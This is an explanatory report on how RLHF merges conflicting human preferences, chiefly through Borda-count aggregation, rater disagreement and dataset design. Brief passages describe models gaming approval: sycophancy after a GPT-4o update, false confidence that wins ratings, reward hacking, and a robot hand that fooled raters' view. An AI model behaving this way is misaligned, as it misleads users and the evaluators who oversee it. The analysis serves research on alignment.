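# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback: combining diverse preferences and learning to mislead evaluators

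## How training on human feedback works and what it rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the internet, which teaches it a lot about language and the world. But predicting how a web page continues is different from answering a question well, and for most questions nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) give the example of humour in *RLHF Deciphered*. A user may want a funny reply, but no one can define "funny" precisely enough for a computer to optimise it. People can still say which of two replies is funnier. RLHF collects such judgments, trains a second model to predict them, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model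 scores highly.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard version of the method to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who used it on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2023 it was the main way to prepare a chatbot for release. Two of its limits come from its design, which merges the judgments of people who disagree into one score and rewards whatever evaluators approve of, including answers that only look good.

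### One round of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a full round of this training at OpenAI, which produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts (the text users type in). The later training steps start from this model.

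The starting model then receives a prompt, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and produces several answers, which a contractor ranks. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors four to nine answers at a time, because a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. They did this for about 33,000 prompts. The next step uses only the winner and loser of each pair and discards how much the contractor preferred the winner and who the contractor was.

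Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp is the exponential function. The choice sharpness, β, measures how reliably a person picks the answer they value more. The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 1.5, B scores 0.5 and β is 1. The difference is 1, so the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A rater with β = 3 would choose A about 95% of the time.

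Ouyang and colleagues leave β out of their formula, which is the same as setting it to 1, so the spread of the scores has the effect β would have had. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the formula's result, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters, against 175 billion for the largest model it helped to train. Fitting it means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising this loss:

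Loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing answer, and E is the average over all comparisons. In the example above, a choice of A adds 0.31 to the total and a choice of B adds 1.31, because B had the lower predicted probability. The average is lowest when the predicted odds match the observed ones. If 73% of choices favour A, the best gap between the scores is 1. That gap is the same whether the choices came from one person who wavers or from a crowd in which 73 out of 100 people always want A.

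In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the thing that training changes. OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts. The policy answers, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy is π, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer y, and π_ref is the starting model. E now averages over the prompts and the policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model rarely gave. The symbol η stands for optimisation strength: a large η makes the penalty cheap and lets training push hard towards high reward. (Many papers write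 the penalty's weight as β, which has nothing to do with the β for choice sharpness.)

The penalty exists because the reward model learned from answers that resemble the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable on answers unlike those. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the best possible policy under this objective. The policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(η · r(x, y)) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gave each of the two earlier answers, whose rewards differ by 1, half the time. At η = 1 the best policy gives A 73% of the time, the same as the share of choices A won. At η = 5 it gives A more than 99% of the time, even though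 B won more than a quarter of the choices.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, solves this formula for the reward. An answer's reward becomes (1/η) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this reward into the loss above lets DPO fit the policy directly to the raters' choices in a single round, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still relies on the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it doesn't protect against either of the two limits.

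### Value, approval and prediction

RLHF trains the policy to maximize a score that is two steps removed from what people value in an answer, such as advice that works or a summary that is true. The first step is a rater's approval, which depends on a limited look at the answer and whatever the rater happens to know. The second is the reward model's prediction of that approval, which is all that the policy's training uses. In InstructGPT's last stage, for example, the 31,000 prompts had no human labels, and the reward model supplied every score.

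Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish the predicted reward from the "oracular reward", an assumed true function that governs what raters choose. RLHF is supposed to raise the average oracular reward, but a developer can only verify that the average predicted reward has risen, which may mean little where the reward model is wrong. Because the oracular reward is assumed to govern raters' choices, it doesn't separate value from approval. Casper and colleagues do separate them, noting that reward models learn human approval and that people sometimes approve of things that don't benefit them.

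Asking people to judge the trained model doesn't close that gap. In the main test of InstructGPT, contractors preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. That is good evidence that people approve of the answers, but such a test uses the same signal as the training, so the two will tend to fail together, as Casper and colleagues point out. Ouyang and colleagues also told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

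An example from Casper and colleagues shows how training on human comparisons can favor the worse answer. Answers of type A are always worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise think B is worth nothing, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the formulas above, the reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and a policy that began with even odds gives A about 88% of the time at η = 5.

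The same numbers can arise when nobody overlooks anything. Suppose only 40% of people have any use for B, and they value it at 10, while the other 60% want A. The comparisons again come out 60 to 40, so the reward model learns the same gap and training produces the same policy.

In the first story, A did not deserve the approval it got, because the raters who chose it would have switched if they had known the relevant facts. In the second, every choice was sound, but the majority's approval decided what everyone gets. The comparisons alone cannot show whether the problem is undeserved approval or whose approval counts, and the two problems need largely different remedies. More time and better tools would help raters who overlook B's merit, but not people who simply want different things. Even a perfectly representative panel of raters can miss a flaw that none of them knows how to spot.

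### Paid raters and users

Whose approval the model is trained to win also depends on how the developer collects feedback. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to follow written instructions and judge several answers to the same prompt side by side. Someone else had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to guess what that person wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that these guesses could be wrong. They also say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

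Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot know what they wanted, but they often have no way to check the answer, which may be why they asked. They usually see one answer and follow no guidelines. Their rating doesn't compare that answer with another, so the Bradley–Terry formula does not apply to it directly. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that comparisons are easier to give and more consistent than absolute ratings, because the worse answer serves as a baseline.

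Developers can combine several kinds of feedback in one training run, and the result depends on how they weight each kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI believes that adding this signal, together with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

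### Which problems RLHF can fix from within

Casper and colleagues divided the known problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could deal with, and fundamental ones, which would take a method other than RLHF to overcome. The tractable problems include choosing representative raters and careless mistakes by raters who are tired or hurried. The fundamental problems include both limits covered in this report, since a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society and a model can mislead the people who evaluate it. People's inability to judge difficult work well, even with unlimited time, is also in the fundamental group.

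"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" acknowledges that its distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is less sharp than the labels suggest. It classes raters seeing too little as a tractable problem, and cites a robot hand that learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and an object instead of reaching for it, because raters watching a flat image could not tell the difference. It classes as fundamental the problem that models learn to sound confident when wrong because confidence wins approval. It is hard to see a deep difference between the two. A fundamental problem may also be fixable, though the paper's definition places the fix outside RLHF. For example, a developer might fix false confidence by keeping human ratings and adding a second reward that checks the facts.

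### How laboratories use RLHF in 2026

Leading laboratories now in fact use methods well outside it. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, has changed. In 2022 the recipe was the single pipeline described above. Open recipes in 2024 added rewards for results that a program can check, such as correct maths answers, and by 2025 these rewards had become the central part of the recipe. In 2026 many developers train separate specialist models and merge them into one, partly because training for maths, code and other skills in a single run eventually improves one skill at the expense of another.

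NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) shows where human approval fits into such a recipe. One stage combines both kinds of training, sending each answer to an automatic checker or a reward model depending on the task. NVIDIA then trains specialists from the resulting model, including an "alignment teacher" trained for chat mainly through RLHF. In the merging stage, the final model writes an answer and shifts its probabilities, word by word, towards those of the specialist assigned to that type of prompt. The alignment teacher is assigned 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. Merging involves no rater or reward model, but anything the alignment teacher learned from being trained for approval can pass to the final model.

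NVIDIA now uses generative reward models, which write out some reasoning before scoring an answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which these work better on unfamiliar answers than Bradley–Terry models do. That should reduce reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without doing better at the task. But NVIDIA still trained its generative model partly on public collections of human preferences, and rewarded it for predicting them. The model predicts approval better, but this does not narrow the gap between how much people approve of an answer and how good it is.

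Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is much briefer. It says that post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and it lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers still do. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses the name RLHF for a stage with no new human judgments. Its developers took the prompts from an existing preference dataset but did not train on the human choices. They scored every answer with an open reward model they had downloaded, so any human preferences that shaped the policy did so indirectly, through that model.

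## Who gives the feedback and how much they disagree

Before training a reward model, a developer has to choose who will give the feedback. OpenAI recruited its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Its screening test measured how often candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers on how to rank answers and which texts to flag as sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both. This screens out careless people, along with careful people who disagree with the researchers. OpenAI also wanted raters who could speak for a range of groups. It could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates for which groups they felt comfortable judging what was sensitive.

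Anthropic was much looser in how it chose and instructed its workers. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it invited US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations, guessing that good writers would be good judges. It did not select for agreement, and mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It hoped for the wisdom of the crowd, but when it reviewed its workers, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

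Neither company's data came with much information about the raters. Most of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a voluntary survey were under 35 and came from Southeast Asia or the United States. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can match its answers to the comparisons. The same is true of a similar survey, answered by 21 people, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project. The rater's identity therefore becomes part of the hidden context, which means anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model.

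Developers have since disclosed less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found that most of the detail came from the early papers. OpenAI published nothing more about how it chose raters for GPT-4 or its successors. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who those people were. The early datasets are still the best evidence of how a large laboratory collects this kind of data.

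### Instructions, prompts and answer pairs

The instructions given to raters can visibly affect how the trained model behaves. When a user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to tell. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned this preference.

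To collect harmlessness data, Anthropic told workers to provoke the model and then continue the conversation with the *more* harmful of two answers. Anthropic later concluded that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended continuing with the less harmful one instead.

The prompts also matter. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page. For most of the project, OpenAI drew those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. About 96% of the text was English. The answers contractors compared came mostly from versions of the starting model.

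Developers also discard some judgments before training. Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. NVIDIA's public release of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, left out examples on which raters disagreed strongly. Such filtering makes the data cleaner, but it also makes people look more decided or more united than they were.

### How often raters agree

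InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77% of the time, so the test did not clearly increase agreement. Anthropic reported about 63%, but that figure compares its researchers with its workers and does not directly measure how often the workers agreed with one another.

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 73% agreement is only 23 points above chance. Leaving ties aside, raters would agree at that rate if every pair of answers split them 84 to 16, but also if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A developer would want to treat those two cases very differently, but most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so it's impossible to tell from the data which pairs were divisive.

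Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model could predict the preferences of people it had not learned from. They split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. The small drop suggests that the model can predict the preferences of new contractors of the same kind nearly as well. It provides little evidence about the public, since all five groups came from the same small workforce.

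Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two larger datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and they disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair, and they disagreed on 24%. These counts leave out pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater on each side thought their preferred answer was *significantly* better.

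### PRISM: linking ratings to people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records much of what the earlier datasets lacked. Its participants were 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited through the research platform Prolific. They included 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, in samples matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then talked to a selection of 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what a good answer was. The 8,011 conversations contain 68,371 scored answers, each linked to a profile under a pseudonym.

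The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. People talked more about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked for a controversial topic, and more about recipes and travel when they could choose freely. The instructions also changed which models did well, so a developer's choice of prompts partly determines which model ranks highest. The small open model zephyr-7b ranked high on controversial topics and poorly in free conversation, while claude-2 did the reverse.

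Rankings varied by region too. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since the order of the top ten models changed even between random samples of 100 people. Better evidence of real disagreement comes from people who happened to ask the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues still found differences in what people preferred within such clusters. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy matters, but they were widely split on whether a model should reflect their values, and the average score was 54 out of 100.

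Datasets this detailed are still rare, so *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised models, went back to PRISM for the features it needed. But PRISM's participants were all English speakers and still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and each prompt had a single rater unless people happened to ask the same thing.

### Community Alignment: when the answers are too alike

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addressed both gaps with Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked the best of four answers and explained their choice 44% of the time. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers.

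The design responded to a problem the same researchers had found in ordinary preference data. Through the polling company YouGov, they showed 60 everyday prompts to representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each prompt came with three answers chosen to differ in values, plus an ordinary answer from a Llama model. For most prompts, the three answers differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, or survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. People's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

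The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that covered only 41% of people's scores. That figure leaves out every time a person chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may overstate how badly the usual style serves people. The classifications of the models' answers are also imperfect, because they came from a GPT-4o judge that was right 80–91% of the time on answers with known labels.

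Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four sampled replies are secular, a religious rater has to choose among them, and the preference data will record a preference about tone or length. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. Asking one model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single go raised the figure to 60%.

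To see whether this affects training, Zhang, Milli and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and had a GPT-4o judge vote consistently for one value, such as tradition. Training on ordinary samples barely moved a model towards that value, even when the samples came from 21 different models. After training on the deliberately varied answers, the model beat the original in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. No humans voted, so the experiment doesn't measure how well training would pick up real people's preferences, but it shows that training can miss even a clear, steady preference when none of the answers offered reflects it. Agreement rates have the same weakness, because they depend on which answers the raters saw.

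### Telling values from mistakes

Some disagreement is just error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls variation from slips, inattention or unclear guidelines "noise" and variation from raters' own beliefs and experiences "signal". The two mix in practice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that ambiguous wording can divide raters along group lines, because different groups read the same text differently.

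Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and tried to sort the disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Answer length played a part in 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some raters miss or forgive, played a part in 14% and 24%. So most disagreement did not come from carelessness, but much of it did not come from a clash of moral values either. Some of it would disappear if the rater had written the prompt and knew what it meant. The researchers inferred raters' reasons from the texts and agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

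Improving the instructions is one way to test why people disagree. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, used 70 full-time workers in China, who at first disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful prompt. The researchers decided that their criteria had been too simple and revised them. With almost daily discussion, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Unclear criteria had evidently caused much of the disagreement. But agreement would also rise if workers learned to predict the researchers' verdict, so a high rate after training is weak evidence that people share a view.

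Other designs reveal more about why people disagree. Having several people judge the same pair, as in Community Alignment, shows whether they disagree about it, and their written explanations can reveal a misreading. Profiles like PRISM's let researchers check whether judgments differ by religion or country. Showing a person the same pair again weeks later would distinguish a settled preference from a random choice.

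Fatigue and distress are harder to catch, because they can push many raters the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for this. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall chance then rises by the product of the two, 3 points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions will not remove the shift.

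Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the effect in preference data, and most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. The audit would need timestamps and, ideally, rater identities. Differences in values should not depend on how many hours someone has been working, so the analyst would check whether choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. The analyst would also check whether raters shift together when a vendor changes its policies. If choices stay stable once the analyst accounts for topic,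 model version and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

### Whose opinions the models reflect

Another approach is to measure whose views a trained model resembles. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a test based on Pew Research Center surveys, and a measure of how closely a model's answers match those of different groups of Americans. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied an extended version of that measure to seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible reply to 493 survey questions, and Elle compared the scores with the answers of 60 groups.

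How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. For PRISM's participants, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the order of groups from closest to furthest match tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views. Prompting a reward model to take a particular group's view was not enough to correct these differences.

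Elle converts rewards into opinion shares with the exponential function, so the result depends on how widely a model's scores are spread. A model whose scores are bunched together will look like an evenly divided public, so it will seem close to any group that is divided. This may explain some of the pattern.

The result also differs from that of the Meta study, in which 21 chatbots leaned secular and self-expressive. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different questions and different models. They suggest that one cannot infer a chatbot's leanings from those of a reward model, or infer either from the raters' demographics. The starting model and the prompts also influence these leanings.

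### Would a representative sample be enough?

Recruiting a representative sample of people to give feedback would help. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of PRISM participants choose one model for everybody, based on average ratings. Larger samples mostly chose better models, and samples made up only of men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well.

In the US data, the whole population gave higher average ratings to models chosen by panels of 100 white participants than to models chosen by representative panels of the same size. But non-white participants were worse off with the white panels' choices. A higher average can hide a loss for a minority, and someone has to decide how much weight to give that loss.

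No model suited most people either. Participants in the US sample preferred the most popular model 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others, which is well above the 25% expected by chance among four.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, explain the limits of sampling. They compare RLHF with voting and separate the problem of predicting what people would think of new answers from the problem of deciding how to combine their views when they conflict. They argue that RLHF research has worked almost entirely on prediction. A representative sample improves the votes but doesn't change the rule for combining them. If the public splits 60 to 40, a perfect sample will show the same split, but a strongly optimised model will still give the majority's answer far more than 60% of the time.

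## How one reward model combines conflicting preferences

When people compare only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. With three or more answers it may not, because one set of scores has to fit several comparisons at once, and often no set fits them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

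Their result covers every kind of hidden context, including the rater's identity, the rater's mood, the instructions they were following and random error. Once the training data mixes these together, the only information left about any two answers a and b is p(a, b), the share of comparisons between them that a wins.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

The theorem applies to an idealised case in which data are unlimited, raters compare pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and the reward model can give any answer any score. The reward model is trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

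Consider what happens to this loss if the score of answer a rises slightly. Each comparison with another answer c changes it in proportion to σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c), which is the win share the model predicts for a minus the share a really gets. If the model predicts too many wins for a, lowering the score reduces the loss. If it predicts too few, raising the score does. At the best fit no change helps, so these differences must add up to zero:

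Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over every other answer c

The right-hand side is a's win share summed over all its opponents, which is its Borda count apart from a constant. Adding one half to each side, as if a had also tied with itself, makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of the score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score.

The equation constrains only each answer's total. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves a stronger result: when scores are fitted with a small penalty on large values, the average win rates determine them completely. Two populations with the same average win rates would therefore get identical scores, even if they disagreed about which of two particular answers is better.

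Without the small penalty, finite scores exist only if the answers don't split into two groups, one of which never loses to the other. This requirement is usually a minor problem when many people judge the same answers. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of preferences in OpenAI's CoVal dataset allow finite scores.

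Much of this mathematics is older than language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to 1929 work by Ernst Zermelo, and the link with Borda count to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues. It also gives a proof that doesn't need uniform sampling. If some answers appear more often than others, the ranking still follows Borda count, but each answer's comparisons are weighted by how often the opposing answer appears.

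Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at the number itself. For an option above 0.8, half the people valued it at double the number and the other half at nothing. The average value rises with the number, so options near 1 are best on average. The best options by Borda count are just below 0.8 and win about 90% of their comparisons, while options just above 0.8 win about 45%. The fitted scores closely followed Borda count.

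### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

Red beats green 5–0 and loses to blue 2–3, for a total of 7 wins. Blue beats each of the others 3–2, for a total of 6. Green gets 2. So red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

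The fitted scores show how this happens. If green's score is 0, the best fit gives blue 1.24 and red 1.55, which leads to these predictions:

| Comparison | People who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Each predicted win rate is off by about 18 percentage points, but each colour's predicted total of wins is exactly right. Red's predicted total, for example, is 5 × (0.82 + 0.58) = 7. Red's perfect record against green raises its score, and on a single scale this must also put it above blue. If the starting model answers each colour a third of the time, the best policy at η = 5 answers red 82% of the time and blue nearly all the rest.

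With green removed, blue beats red 3–2, its score is 0.41 higher than red's, and the same training produces blue 88% of the time. Nobody has changed their preference between red and blue, and green was nobody's favourite.

In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, red outranks blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. In RLHF those answers usually come from the starting model, so how often it gives each answer helps decide the ranking. The model could also give the same answer in several wordings. With four wordings of blue, one red and one green, green's share drops to a sixth and blue outranks red. Halpern and colleagues think this sensitivity to near-copies matters especially for language models, which easily produce many paraphrases of one answer.

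Most people rank Blue first, so it is a majority winner. It is also a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a training method should return such an option when there is one, and they propose a different voting rule, maximal lotteries, that does this.

There is also a case for red, because two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count rewards broad acceptability. That is a reasonable goal for a compromise, though critics complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. People can disagree about which colour should win, but it is much harder to defend a result that depends on how often the starting model happened to write "green".

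Majority rule doesn't always produce a winner either. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red beats blue 2–1, blue beats green 2–1, and green beats red 2–1. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a cycle must exist whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Under Borda count, the three colours tie. In practice, Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect random variation in training to give one colour a slightly higher reward, and a policy optimised strongly enough for that reward will then favour that colour for no good reason.

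### Strong and weak preferences count the same

A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

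Suppose that 80% of users gain 0.1 when the chatbot omits the grant, because the answer is shorter, and 20% lose 10, because they never learn that they could afford college. Since 80% prefer the answer without the grant, the reward model scores it higher by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. At η = 5, a policy that starts with even odds of mentioning the grant ends up omitting it 99.9% of the time. But omitting it leaves users worse off by 1.92 on average (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.92).

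If the low-income students lost only 0.1 instead of 10, omitting the grant would be better on average, by 0.06, but the votes would be the same. No method of fitting scores to those votes can therefore distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which of two answers has the higher average value.

The example assumes that everyone chooses without error. If people instead choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, users with 0.1 at stake pick the shorter answer 52.5% of the time, while the low-income students almost never do. The shorter answer then gets 42% of the votes and loses. Inconsistent choices therefore give some information about how much people care, but only if those with little at stake really do waver. A student who finds the paragraph about grants mildly irrelevant may well reject it every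 time. How consistently people choose the answer they prefer therefore affects distortion, which is how much average benefit a method can lose in the worst case.

A reward model can overrule the majority as well as neglect minorities who care a lot, as another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Answer X is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Answer Y is worth 3 to 90% of people, including everyone who values X, and 1 to the others. Answer Z is worth 2 to everyone. X has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z, and 60% of people prefer it to each rival. But the reward model ranks Y first, because Y's vote shares, 40% against X and 90% against Z, add up to 130%, while X's add up to 120%.

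Borda count does this because it uses each person's ranking of the answers instead of how much they value each one. For the people who love X, a jump from 2 to 10 counts the same as a jump from 2 to 3 if no other answer lies in between. This hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to those people could be dangerous.

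Hidden context is not always harmful. If each person's valuation of an answer is the average value plus random noise, and the noise is independent across answers with the same well-behaved distribution for each, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value. This is roughly true when raters agree but are slightly inconsistent. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people much more than others do, as an answer about financial aid will.

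### Two instructions in one dataset

Hidden context can also come from the developer. Anthropic asked its workers to judge some conversations by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both sets receives no label showing which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues used these data to test how mixing the two standards affects a real reward model.

Their first attempt found little conflict because the provocative prompts in the harmlessness data revealed which standard applied, so the context was not really hidden. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They then tested three reward models built on Llama-2-7B, a small open model, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

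The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. The model trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at predicting which answers people found helpful. The model trained on both was almost as accurate on helpfulness as the helpfulness-only model (68.2% against 72.6%), and it scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

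This result shows that mixing standards can make a reward model prefer answers that one of those standards was meant to rule out. It is not specific evidence for Borda count, because any compromise between the two standards might produce an intermediate result. The effect also appeared after the researchers deliberately made the standards impossible to infer, and they tested reward models rather than chatbots trained on them. The same paper proposes distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, partly to detect this kind of conflict.

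### The incentive to misreport

Under Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about a comparison that doesn't include their favourite. In the colour example, suppose two of blue's three supporters claim to like green better than red. Red's wins fall from 7 to 5, green's rise to 4, and blue comes first with the same 6 as before.

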